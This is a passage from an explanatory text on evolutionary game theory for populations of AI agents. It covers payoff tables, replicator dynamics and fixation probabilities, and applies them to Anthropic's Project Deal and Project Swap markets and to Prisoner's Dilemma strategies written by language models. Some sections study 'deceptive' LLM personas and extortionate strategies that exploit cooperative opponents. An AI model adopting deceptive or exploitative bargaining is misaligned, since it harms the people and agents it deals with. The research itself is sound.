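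The counts in the table assume a single run of each mix or pairing. When payoffs are noisy, each may have to be run a hundred times or more.

### From trading programs to Project Deal

Automated traders suited these methods because different teams had written them and nobody knew how they would behave together. The 2003 contest in the computer-manufacturing game had bouts of ruinous price cutting, and researchers later used a payoff table to explain why. Others used the method to design traders. In 2006, Phelps and colleagues searched for a strategy that would earn the most against the mix they expected existing strategies to settle into. In 2021, Wang and colleagues repeated the whole analysis for 18 versions of a financial market, each with and without a trader who manipulates prices, because the strategies traders settle on depend on the number of traders and the conditions.

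Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) extended the comparison of trading agents to language models trading real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each employee's answers went into their agent's system prompt, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat software without checking back with anyone.

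The company ran four versions of this market in parallel, with the same people and the same belongings. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People exchanged goods based on the deals from only one version, and they learned which one after filling in a survey. It was an all-Opus market, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

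Anthropic compared what the same item sold for in different versions of the market. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each, when the average across all four markets was between five and six.

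Users didn't seem to notice the difference. They gave deals made by Opus an average fairness rating of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices to begin with.

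### What happens if everyone switches

In a market where everyone has Haiku, a user who switches to Opus gains $2.68 on each sale and $2.45 on each purchase, an average of about $2.57 per trade if they buy as often as they sell.

Suppose everyone else then switches to Opus too. Opus sellers push each price up by $2.68 and Opus buyers push it down by $2.45, so prices end up 23 cents higher than they were between two Haiku agents. Sellers gain those 23 cents and buyers lose them, so a user who buys and sells equally often is no better or worse off than before anyone switched. Anyone who still has Haiku loses about $2.57 per trade compared with the others.

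If Opus cost an extra dollar per trade to run, the choice of model would be a social dilemma, judging by prices alone. Each user would still gain by switching from Haiku to Opus, whatever the others did, but if everyone switched, each would be a dollar per trade worse off than if everyone had kept Haiku.

This calculation assumes that the models caused the price differences. Anthropic points out that the agents chose their own trades, so the estimates could be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. The calculation also assumes that Opus gains the same amount against either model. That may be wrong, because Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated buyer effect. Haiku may do especially badly against a strong seller, or the two groups may have bought different things.

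Another assumption is that Opus's advantage stays the same as more people use it. Project Deal couldn't test this, because the all-Opus markets had no other model to compare Opus with, and both mixed markets had roughly the same mix. One mixed market with five Opus agents and another with five Haiku agents would have been a better test of frequency dependence than two with an even split.

The calculation also leaves out the extra deals. If Opus finds trades that would otherwise not happen, everyone could be better off in a market where all agents run on it. But Opus users may only have been taking deals from Haiku users. Every agent in the real market ran on Opus, but that market had slightly less than a quarter of the deals across all four versions (186 of 782). This is no evidence that Opus creates more trade overall, though a single market can't settle the question.

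### Re-running the same market

Project Deal's four markets were too few to show how much results vary by luck. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel in which employees at six offices each brought a book to give away. Each had a short chat with Claude about their reading tastes, and an agent then traded on their behalf. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so success could be measured without relying on users to notice a bad deal. Across pairs of books, the agent's preference matched its user's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

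Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did, which agrees with Project Deal's result for aggressive bargaining. This may be specific to haggling, since changing the prompt alone was enough to ruin accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market.

Re-running a market in software is also the practical way to fill in a payoff table. Once people have stated what they want, their agents can trade again in any mix of designs without anyone bringing another book.

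### Choosing the rivals

Many developers test an agent against copies of itself because those are the easiest opponents to get. In a five-bidder version of the auction, 30% bidders earn 37.6 each when they play only against copies, and such a test would show nothing wrong. But if one of them switches to 50%, it earns 39.2 and the other four drop to 32.0. With three bidders, the same change lowers the switcher's payoff from 51.5 to 44.2, so a test in a small market can also mislead a developer about a larger one.

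Testing against a wide range of rivals helps only if the range resembles what the agent will meet. Axelrod's old programs lost their lead when the field changed. Adding entries that behave just like existing ones can also change a ranking. Suppose a benchmark contains Tit for Tat and always-defect, and scores each by its average against every entry, including itself. Tit for Tat wins, 19.5 to 12. If someone then submits 20 reworded versions of always-defect, Tit for Tat's average falls to 9.95, below always-defect's 10.18.

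If the developer knows roughly which designs are in use, the simplest remedy is to weight each rival design by its share. Otherwise, the developer can use a method that Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2007. The first step is to find an equilibrium, a mix of designs in which no agent would gain by switching. The second is to rank each design by how much an agent would lose by running it while all the others stick to that mix. Adding reworded duplicates doesn't affect this ranking, and neither does adding weak designs that nobody would use in equilibrium.

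However, if a game has more than one equilibrium, the designs can rank differently at each one. In the worked example, a population made up entirely of Tit for Tat agents is an equilibrium, and so is one made up entirely of defectors. Tit for Tat ranks first in the first population and last in the second, so the developer still needs to know which population the agent will join.

### How many runs are enough

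The worked case used expected payoffs, but scores in a real tournament would also depend heavily on luck. With a 10% chance of ending after each round, some matches last one round and others last 30. When three of the 24 agents are copies of Tit for Tat, they earn 7 points more than the defectors on average. If match lengths are independent, the gap between the two designs' average scores has a standard deviation of about 41 points across runs, so the defectors would score higher in nearly half of all single runs.

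Averaging over more runs reduces this error, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of runs. It takes about 140 runs to bring the standard error down to 3.5 points, half the size of the lead. Halving it again would take about 560 runs.

Analysts can often use fewer runs if they correct for luck that they can observe. Matches between two copies of Tit for Tat earn the most per round, so a run in which those matches happen to be long overstates Tit for Tat's payoff. The analyst can record the length of every match and adjust each score to what it would have been at average length. In this example the adjustment removes all the noise, because length is the only random element. In the computer-manufacturing game, luck came mainly from customer demand, and Wellman and colleagues report that adjusting for it cut the number of runs needed by up to half.

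With too few runs, researchers can also find equilibria that don't exist. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auctions with three bidders and looked for approximate equilibria after 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 runs of each combination of strategies. Many of the apparent equilibria after 100 runs were false, and the false ones steadily disappeared as the number of runs increased.

Resampling lets an analyst estimate, without new runs, how much a conclusion depends on luck. If the analyst has 20 results for a mix, they draw 20 at random from those results, allowing repeats, and take the average. Doing this for every mix gives a slightly different payoff table, one that could plausibly have come from another set of runs. The analyst repeats the process many times and counts how often the conclusion still holds.

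Wellman and colleagues tried this on an auction with two bidders, for which they could also work out the exact answer. From 20 runs per mix, they estimated an equilibrium in which bidders choose 30% about a third of the time and 70% otherwise. They then made 50 resampled tables and calculated how much a bidder could gain in each by leaving that equilibrium. The gain averaged 0.24 and was below 0.72 in 95% of the tables. In the exact game it was only 0.01, so the estimate was better than the resampling suggested. A general formula based on the number of runs and the variance of the payoffs could guarantee only that the table's entries were within about 5.6 of the true values, which is too loose to be useful.

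Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled 15 games per pairing of personas to make 2,000 tables. When agents couldn't send messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the tables and an all-deceptive one in 26%. When they could send messages, the benevolent persona became the most likely winner, with an all-benevolent population stable in 70% of the tables. Fifteen games per pairing were enough to identify a favorite, but not to rule out a different winner.

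Resampling works only if the results being redrawn are independent. The rounds of a repeated game aren't, because agents react to what happened earlier, so the analyst should redraw whole games. Deals in the same market aren't independent either. In Project Deal, all the agents in a version competed for the same goods, so one lucky early sale could affect many later ones. The 782 deals therefore contain much less information than 782 separate experiments would, and only two of the four markets had both models in them. Project Swap's dozens of re-runs are a better basis for resampling because each is a new market.

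## Testing whether a newcomer can spread

When agents meet in pairs and only two designs are present, four entries of a payoff table are enough to test a newcomer.

### Four payoffs and four outcomes

Call the newcomer A and the incumbent B. The four payoffs are:

- *a*, what A earns against another A
- *b*, what A earns against B
- *c*, what B earns against A
- *d*, what B earns against another B

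In a large population where agents meet at random, A's share *x* is also the chance that an agent's next opponent runs A. An A agent therefore earns *xa* + (1 − *x*)*b* on average, and a B agent earns *xc* + (1 − *x*)*d*. Subtracting gives A's lead:

*x*(*a* − *c*) + (1 − *x*)(*b* − *d*)

While A is rare, nearly every opponent runs B, so A grows if *b* is greater than *d*. Once A is common, nearly every opponent runs A, and A keeps its position if *a* is greater than *c*. Between these extremes the lead changes along a straight line, so it can switch sign only once. Ties aside, that leaves four outcomes:

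| | *a* greater than *c* | *a* less than *c* |
|---|---|---|
| *b* greater than *d* | A takes over from any share | A and B coexist |
| *b* less than *d* | A takes over only above a threshold share | B wins from any share |

The lead is zero when A's share equals

(*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*)

In the threshold case, A's share grows when it is above this level and shrinks when it is below. In the coexistence case, the reverse happens, so A's share moves toward this level from either side. In Maynard Smith and Price's animal contests, for example, Hawk and Mouse do equally well when 57% of the animals are Hawks.

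Designs tend to coexist when one of them benefits from something that its own copies use up. Tilman, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of forecasting for decision making in dynamic environments*, modelled agents whose choices make a shared environment swing between good and bad states. Most were myopic, looking only at current payoffs, while a few gave up a fixed amount of payoff to forecast the environment. The forecasters spread at first because they switched strategy at better moments. But their choices also dampened the swings, which made forecasts less useful, and myopic agents, which kept the payoff that forecasters gave up, could then persist. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small pilot where agents win by choosing the less crowded side. A stronger Gemini model had a slight, noisy edge when one of 11 agents ran it, but did worse than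 a weaker model when 55% of the agents ran it.

The formula assumes that the four payoffs are constant, but they may change if agents learn from their matches, because the mix of designs affects what they learn. He and Libgober (2020) show in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* that A can earn more than B against both kinds of opponent when most agents are copies of A, yet earn less than B when most are copies of B, because matches between copies of B lead them to more profitable beliefs. For agents with memory, an analyst should therefore measure all four payoffs twice, once with A rare and once with A common.

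### How long matches have to last

For Tit for Tat (A) against always-defect (B), everything depends on the length of the match:

| Chance of ending after each round | Average rounds | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Threshold share of Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 1/17 (5.9%) |
| 25% | 4 | 12 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1/5 (20%) |
| 75% | 1.33 | 4 | 0.33 | 5.33 | 1.33 | None: always-defect wins |

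If the average match lasts *L* rounds, the threshold is 1/(2*L* − 3). Against a defector, Tit for Tat scores 1 point less in the first round than another defector would, so *d* − *b* stays at 1, while its advantage among its own copies grows by 2 points with every extra round. If matches last two rounds or fewer on average, no share of Tit for Tat is large enough for it to spread.

A share of 1/17 is 1.4 copies among 24 agents, but Tit for Tat needed three in the worked case because no agent plays itself. This raises the threshold by (*a* − *d*)/(*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*) copies, which here is 20/17, or about 1.2. Among 1,000 agents, the same correction only raises the threshold from 58.8 copies to 60.

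### Evolutionary stability

An incumbent may face many possible newcomers. John Maynard Smith's conditions for an evolutionarily stable strategy, which Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, restate, require it to resist every one of them. In the notation above, incumbent B resists newcomer A if either of these holds:

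- *d* is greater than *b*
- *d* equals *b*, and *c* is greater than *a*

The second condition applies when both designs earn the same against the incumbent. The rare matches against the newcomer then determine which design does better.

Tit for Tat resists defectors under the first condition, since 30 is greater than 14. It doesn't resist a design that always cooperates, because all four payoffs are then 30 and neither condition holds. Only chance can then change the two designs' shares. If unconditional cooperators come to make up more than 4/9 of the population, a rare defector earns more than Tit for Tat and can spread, because it earns 50 against each unconditional cooperator.

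Averages can also mislead when payoffs fluctuate for everyone at once. Kroumi (2026), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Stability under Random Payoffs*, studies populations in which growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so whether a newcomer spreads depends on the average logarithm of its growth rather than its average growth. Suppose the incumbent's numbers stay constant, while a newcomer's grow by 60% in good months and halve in bad ones. If good and bad months are equally common, the newcomer grows by 5% in the average month, but one of each leaves it with only 80% of its copies. Kroumi also finds that a newcomer that ties with the incumbent may fade very slowly, so a design that keeps a small share for a long time could still be disappearing.

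### Winning every match and still dying out

The test does not compare *b* with *c*, the scores of the two designs when they play each other, so a design can beat its rival in every match and still disappear.

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy depends only on the last round and has four probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of the two players' moves. Press and Dyson showed how to choose these probabilities so that the opponent gets the same average score whatever it does. They named the strategies "zero-determinant", after a step in the mathematics.

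Adami and Hintze tested a zero-determinant strategy that cooperates with a probability of 99% after mutual cooperation, 97% after the opponent exploited it, 2% after it exploited the opponent, and 1% after mutual defection. Over a long match, any opponent averages 2 points a round against it. Pavlov is a strategy that repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches. When the two meet, the zero-determinant strategy averages about 2.45 points a round and Pavlov averages 2.

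But two copies of Pavlov earn 3 each, while two copies of the zero-determinant strategy earn only 2 each. A rare zero-determinant agent among Pavlovs earns 2.45 while the others earn 3, so its share of the population shrinks. When zero-determinant agents are common, both designs earn 2 against them, so the tie condition applies. Pavlov meets it because Pavlov earns 3 against other Pavlovs, and the zero-determinant strategy earns only 2.45 against them. In Adami and Hintze's calculations, Pavlov took over even when it started with 10% of the population, and simulations with 1,024 agents gave much the same result.

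Extortionate strategies, another branch of the family, fix the ratio between the two players' gains above the 1 point that each would get from mutual defection. With an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner gains three times as much as its opponent. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extortioner earns 3.73 a round and the opponent 1.91. The opponent can't do better by changing its play, and an opponent that learns to maximise its own score also maximises the extortioner's.

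But an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so two copies get stuck defecting and earn 1 each. As incumbents, extortioners can't even keep out unconditional cooperators, who earn 1.91 against them. The formula predicts that the two designs coexist, with extortioners making up 44% of the population.

The same reasoning explains the finding in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) that zero-determinant strategies can become established only in very small populations. With two agents, one of each design, neither ever meets its own copy, so the head-to-head result alone decides which design scores higher. In larger populations, matches between copies count for more. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) identifies "generous" zero-determinant strategies, which forgive defectors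 and accept a lower score than their opponents. In all but the smallest populations, these resist replacement and can displace uncooperative zero-determinant strategies.

An extortionate program may still do well if it deals only with people. In the experiment reported in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), human players cooperated with extortionate programs as often as with generous ones, and more as time went on. The extortionate programs scored significantly higher than the generous ones, and half of them scored higher than they would have through mutual cooperation. But they never played one another, so a bargaining agent that does well in trials with human customers could do badly once those customers use the same agent to bargain for them.

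A design that would spread if copied exactly may still fail if copying is imperfect. Adami and Hintze's zero-determinant strategy out-earns one forgiving cooperator, 2.125 to 2.11, and should displace it if every copy is exact. When they let copies mutate, the population instead evolved toward the cooperator, because most mutants of a zero-determinant strategy are not zero-determinant. Prompts that users reword as they pass them on could be fragile in the same way.

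### Chance in small populations

So far, the design that earns more has always grown. In a small population, luck also affects which agents get copied, so a newcomer can die out despite an advantage or take over without one. A newcomer's fixation probability is the chance that the descendants of a single copy eventually fill the population. If the newcomer earns the same as everyone else, this probability is 1/*N* in a population of *N* agents, because each agent is equally likely to be the ancestor of the final population. Selection favours the newcomer's takeover if the probability is higher than 1/*N*. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) applies this test to language models by placing a single agent that runs one model in a population that runs another.

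The standard model is the Moran process. At each step, one agent gets copied, with a chance proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random. If *f*ᵢ and *g*ᵢ are the payoffs of A and B when there are *i* copies of A, the fixation probability of a single A is

1 / (1 + *r*₁ + *r*₁*r*₂ + … + *r*₁*r*₂⋯*r*ₙ₋₁), where *r*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ/*f*ᵢ and *n* is the number of agents

For Tit for Tat among 24 agents, with a 10% chance of ending, this gives:

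| Copies of Tit for Tat at the start | Chance that it takes over | Chance for a design with equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 4% |
| 2 | 24% | 8% |
| 3 | 37% | 13% |
| 4 | 50% | 17% |
| 6 | 71% | 25% |
| 12 | 98% | 50% |

A single Tit for Tat earns less than the defectors around it, yet it takes over nearly three times as often as a design with equal payoffs would. It needs only a little luck to reach three copies, but even from there it dies out in 63% of cases. A single defector among 23 Tit for Tats takes over about once in 95,000 attempts.

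In 2004 Martin Nowak and colleagues found that, in cases with a threshold, a single newcomer's fixation probability is above 1/*N* if the threshold share is below one third. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) cites an explanation for the figure of one third. Averaged over the newcomer's history, its descendants meet B twice as often as they meet A. Matches against B therefore count double, and selection favours A if *a* + 2*b* is greater than *c* + 2*d*, which rearranges to a threshold below one third. Tit for Tat meets this condition if matches last more than three rounds on average. If they last between two and three, it has a threshold but is less likely to take over from one copy than a design with the same payoffs as its rival.

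*Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) gives a related condition for A to be more likely to displace B than B is to displace A. For two-player games, the condition is that *a* + *b* is greater than *c* + *d*, which means the threshold is below one half.

The one-third rule holds for a wide range of copying processes, according to *Universality of weak selection* (2010). But it assumes a large population of constant size, payoffs summed over pairwise interactions, and weak selection, meaning that payoffs only slightly influence who gets copied. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) shows that the rule can fail when the population is growing, as most populations of AI agents now are. In games with more than two players, the condition no longer depends on the threshold alone.

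The assumption of weak selection matters most for a newcomer that starts below its threshold. Suppose each user compares their agent with another one at random, and is more likely to switch the further ahead the other agent is. If users copy an agent with a 10-point lead 52.5% of the time, a single Tit for Tat among 24 agents has a 13% chance of taking over. If they copy it 73% of the time, the chance falls to 1.3%, well below 1/24. Strong selection can therefore protect an incumbent even when everyone would be better off without it. To get from one copy to three, Tit for Tat needs users to switch to it while it is behind, and users who respond strongly to payoffs rarely do.

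### Strategies written by language models

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) ran a Moran process with strategies written by language models. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were asked for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 25 of each, and ChatGPT-4o turned these into programs. In this experiment, an agent's attitude is its design. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and for every match an agent drew a new strategy at random from the 25 with its attitude.

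Each population had 12 agents and evolved until all had the same attitude. Some populations started with four agents of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. The researchers ran each condition 100 times and repeated these runs with noise, which gave each move a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

Cooperative and neutral strategies were nearly identical. Both usually opened by cooperating and then played much like Tit for Tat, so one can treat them as a single peaceful design and apply the formula. When ChatGPT-4o wrote strategies from a plain prompt, aggressive agents averaged 1.81 points a round against each other, and peaceful agents averaged 1.55 against them. Against peaceful agents, other peaceful agents averaged 2.99 and aggressive agents about 2.18. The peaceful design's threshold is therefore 24%. With the correction for a small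 population, that is almost exactly four agents out of 12, which is how many peaceful agents were in the mix with an aggressive majority. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the threshold is only 7%, or fewer than two agents.

Putting these payoffs into the Moran formula gives predictions to compare with the results:

| Model | Aggressive agents at the start | Aggressive takeovers predicted | Aggressive takeovers observed |
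|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 4 of 12 | 21% | 14% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 8 of 12 | 61% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 of 12 | 5% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 of 12 | 36% | 36% |

With 100 runs per condition, errors of four or five percentage points are normal, so the fit is good. Four payoffs account for most of what happened in these populations, even though the strategies were many lines of code long.

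Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. Both studies asked for strategies in three ways: with a plain prompt, with the same prompt followed by self-critique, and with a realistic scenario, such as trade talks, that avoided the language of game theory. The next table shows some of the results. If payoffs had no influence, aggression would take over in 33% of runs that start with four aggressive agents and 67% of runs that start with eight.

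| Model and prompt | Aggressive against aggressive | Cooperative against aggressive | Aggressive takeovers from 4 of 12 | From 8 of 12 | From 4 of 12, with noise | From 8 of 12, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | 1.00 | 1.89 | 2% | 12% | 24% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-critique | 2.43 | 2.77 | 23% | 59% | 29% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, plain | 1.02 | 1.07 | 2% | 22% | 14% | 52% |
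| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | 1.99 | 2.40 | 14% | 36% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 1.23 | 1.24 | 2% | 24% | 20% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scenario | 1.29 | 0.99 | 24% | 65% | 40% | 77% |

Without noise, aggressive agents took over less often than their share of the starting population would suggest, in all 12 combinations of model and prompt and from both starting mixes. When the starting mix was balanced, cooperative agents took over most often in ten combinations and neutral agents in the other two. When most agents started out aggressive, an aggressive takeover was still the most common outcome in seven of the 12.

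The payoffs again explain much of the variation. With the plain prompt, cooperative strategies from all four newer models earned at least slightly more against aggressive opponents than aggressive strategies did, so they could spread without first reaching a threshold share of the population. With the scenario prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced aggressive strategies that earned more against each other than its cooperative strategies earned against them. The cooperative strategies then did face a threshold, and the aggressive ones kept nearly their full starting share of wins.

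Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies took over from an aggressive majority 59% of the time with self-critique, up from 12% without it. This is partly because self-critique made the strategies less aggressive. They earned 2.43 against each other, which requires a good deal of cooperation, so a population labelled "all aggressive" can be fairly peaceful.

Noise increased aggressive takeovers in all 12 combinations. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because a defection might be an accident, so opponents are slower to punish it. Takeovers can increase even when aggression remains the worse design. Among ChatGPT-4o's self-critiqued strategies, aggressive agents still earned less than cooperative ones against every attitude with noise, but the gaps were about half as large. Smaller gaps mean weaker selection, and the results moved toward the 33% and 67% that chance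 alone would produce. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash, with self-critique or a scenario, clearly exceeded 67% when starting from an aggressive majority.

The differences between companies' models are harder to interpret. In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, each company's model also converted its own strategies into code, so a model that codes badly could look like one that strategises badly. The experiment used only one set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt, and more runs wouldn't show how a new set would do. Every population in both studies used strategies from a single model, so neither study shows whose agents would win in a mixed population.

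### Minorities that never switch

A company, a government or an attacker can also keep a minority of agents running one design regardless of its payoff. If that minority's share is above the design's threshold, everyone else would get a higher payoff by switching to the design, even before any of them has adopted it. The threshold then acts as a critical mass, so a design whose payoffs produce no threshold should have no critical mass.

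*Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019) simulated populations in which a fixed minority of players always cooperate. In a stag hunt, a game where cooperating pays best if enough others cooperate, a minority of about 15% tipped ordinary players from almost no cooperation to full cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the fixed cooperators had little effect. In a game where cooperators and defectors coexist, defectors exploited them, and ordinary players cooperated somewhat less. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (2024) reports more favorable results. It found that bots can raise cooperation among ordinary players when everyone can meet everyone, but it tested only mild dilemmas.

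Bots can do more if they respond to what others do or change who meets whom. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, placed bots at random in a network where ordinary players imitate successful neighbours but never the bots. Suppose each player has four neighbours, and helping one lowers the player's payoff by 2 units and raises the neighbour's by 7. Cooperation loses without bots. By their formula, it becomes the more common choice in the long run once 4.8% of the network consists of bots that, like Tit for Tat, reward cooperators and punish defectors. Bots that do nothing can achieve the same result, because they separate cooperators from defectors, but they have to make up 16.7% of the network.

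In simulations with these payoffs, cooperation peaked when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network. Above that share, the bots kept cooperators apart and the benefit declined. A design can thus be well above its critical mass and still have too many copies for its purpose.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for language models. Pairs of agents each named a letter, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last few rounds but didn't know they belonged to a larger group. After a population of 24 or 48 agents had settled on one of two letters, the researchers introduced agents that always named the other letter. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent interactions were matches again.

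If only payoffs mattered, the critical mass would be 50%, because an agent does best by naming the letter its next partner is more likely to name. Earlier experiments with people found a critical mass of about 25%. Among populations of language models, it ranged from 2% (one agent out of 48) with Llama 3 to 67% with the older Llama 2. Agents running Llama 3.1 abandoned one of the letters without any outside pressure.

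The critical mass also depended on which letter was established first. Overturning the letter that agents favoured took a larger minority. Agents showed no preference on their first move, but by the third they had begun to favour one letter, because they reacted differently to the same history of successes and failures when the letters were swapped. Testing agents one at a time would have missed this bias.

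The committed agents in this experiment never multiplied. The other agents kept the same model and prompt but changed their behaviour, reacting to a handful of remembered rounds instead of comparing payoffs. A small critical mass therefore doesn't mean that a rare design out-earned a common one. All four models are now old, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites assessments that find language-model agents inconsistent and biased in social simulations. The critical mass also varied more than thirtyfold across models and letters, so a developer would have to measure it for their own model and convention.

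## Predicting where the mix of designs settles

A new design that can spread may take over, level off at some share of the population, or create conditions that let a third design displace it. Predicting where the mix settles therefore requires tracking the shares of all the designs at once, usually with the replicator equation.

### The replicator equation

Let *x*ᵢ be the share of design *i*, *f*ᵢ the average payoff of its copies in the current mix, and *F* the average payoff of the whole population. The design's share then changes at the rate

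*x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *F*)

The term in brackets is the design's lead over the average agent. The design's share grows when the lead is positive and shrinks when it is negative. The equation includes the factor *x*ᵢ because people can only copy agents that already exist. With the same lead, a design with a 20% share gains ten times as many percentage points as one with a 2% share.

Suppose 20% of agents in a large population play Tit for Tat and 80% always defect, and each match has a 10% chance of ending after each round. Tit for Tat earns 13.2 points a match and a defector earns 10.8, so the population average is 11.28. Tit for Tat earns 1.92 more than the average, so its share rises at a rate of 0.2 × 1.92 = 0.384. The defectors' share changes at a rate of 0.8 × (10.8 − 11.28) = −0.384. The two changes cancel, so the shares continue to add up to 100%.

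The equation has no fixed unit of time, so a unit could be a day or a year. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes how fast the shares move but not the path they follow.

Imitation leads to this equation if users sometimes compare their agent with a randomly chosen one and switch with a probability proportional to how far their agent is behind. The net flow of users from design *j* to design *i* is then proportional to *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ(*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ), and summing this over all rival designs gives the formula above. The equation fits less well where agents disappear only by going bankrupt, or where a developer moves all its users to a new version in one day. It also doesn't introduce new designs, so a design that starts with a share of zero stays at zero.

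### Reading the flow diagram

Researchers usually draw the equation for three designs as a triangle. Each corner stands for a population in which every agent runs the same design. Along each edge, one design is missing, and at the centre each design has a third of the population. An arrow at each point shows which way the shares move from there.

Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, give an example with cars meeting at a junction. A car gets 1 if it drives through, 0.7 if it stops, and 0 if both cars drive and collide. If each car comes from the left half the time and from the right half the time, three of their rules have these average payoffs:

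| Rule | Against "never give way" | Against "always give way" | Against "give way to the right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never give way | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always give way | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Give way to the right | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A corner is stable if the incumbent's payoff against itself is the largest number in its column. Here only "give way to the right" meets this condition. If all three rules start with some share, the arrows lead to the corner where every agent uses that rule.

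If no cars give way to the right, "never give way" and "always give way" coexist. "Never" does well while most cars stop for it and badly once it is common. The shares settle at 30% "never" and 70% "always", where both rules earn 0.7. A few cars that give way to the right would also earn 0.7 in this mix, but they would spread and end the coexistence because they do better when they meet each other.

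If "give way to the left" replaces "always give way", two cars that give way to opposite sides earn only 0.35 on average, while two that give way to the same side earn 0.85. The two corners where all cars give way to the same side are stable, and whichever of these two rules is more common at the start takes over, however many cars never give way. An outcome's basin is the set of starting mixes that lead to it. With two designs, the boundary between basins is the threshold share from the previous section, and with three it is a line or curve across the triangle.

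The mix of designs doesn't always settle. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that mostly plays Rock favours Paper, which then favours Scissors, which favours Rock again. If a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, the shares travel around a closed loop forever. If a win adds 2 and a loss subtracts 1, they spiral inward until each design has a third. If a win adds 1 and a loss subtracts 2, they spiral outward, and each design in turn comes close to 100%. In a finite population, this eventually ends when one design loses its last copy. If Rock dies out first, Scissors takes over, because it beats Paper and no longer faces Rock.

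The design that leads at the start doesn't always win, because each design's score changes with the mix. Suppose Tit for Tat, always-defect and always-cooperate each start with a third of the population, again with a 10% chance that a match ends after each round. Always-defect earns the most at first, at 24.7 points a match, against 23 for Tit for Tat and 20 for always-cooperate. It grows to about 40% of the population by exploiting always-cooperate, but as always-cooperate becomes scarce, always-defect falls behind Tit for Tat and dies out. The mix settles at roughly 84% Tit for Tat and 16% always-cooperate. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, contains similar cases, in which models do well in the varied starting population but are outcompeted as the mix changes.

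### Three personas

Tirapongprasert and colleagues applied the replicator equation to their neutral, deceptive and benevolent personas. The agents played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. These are the average payoffs per round:

| Persona | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
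| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The table isn't labelled to show whether the agents could send each other messages. It almost certainly comes from the games with messages, because the benevolent corner is the only stable one, as in the researchers' diagram for those games. Their diagram for the games without messages favours the neutral persona.

In an even mix, benevolent agents earn 1.97, neutral agents 1.91 and deceptive agents 1.59. The average is 1.82, so the shares of benevolent and neutral agents grow while the share of deceptive agents shrinks. Benevolent agents earn more than neutral ones against every opponent, so they eventually displace the neutral agents too.

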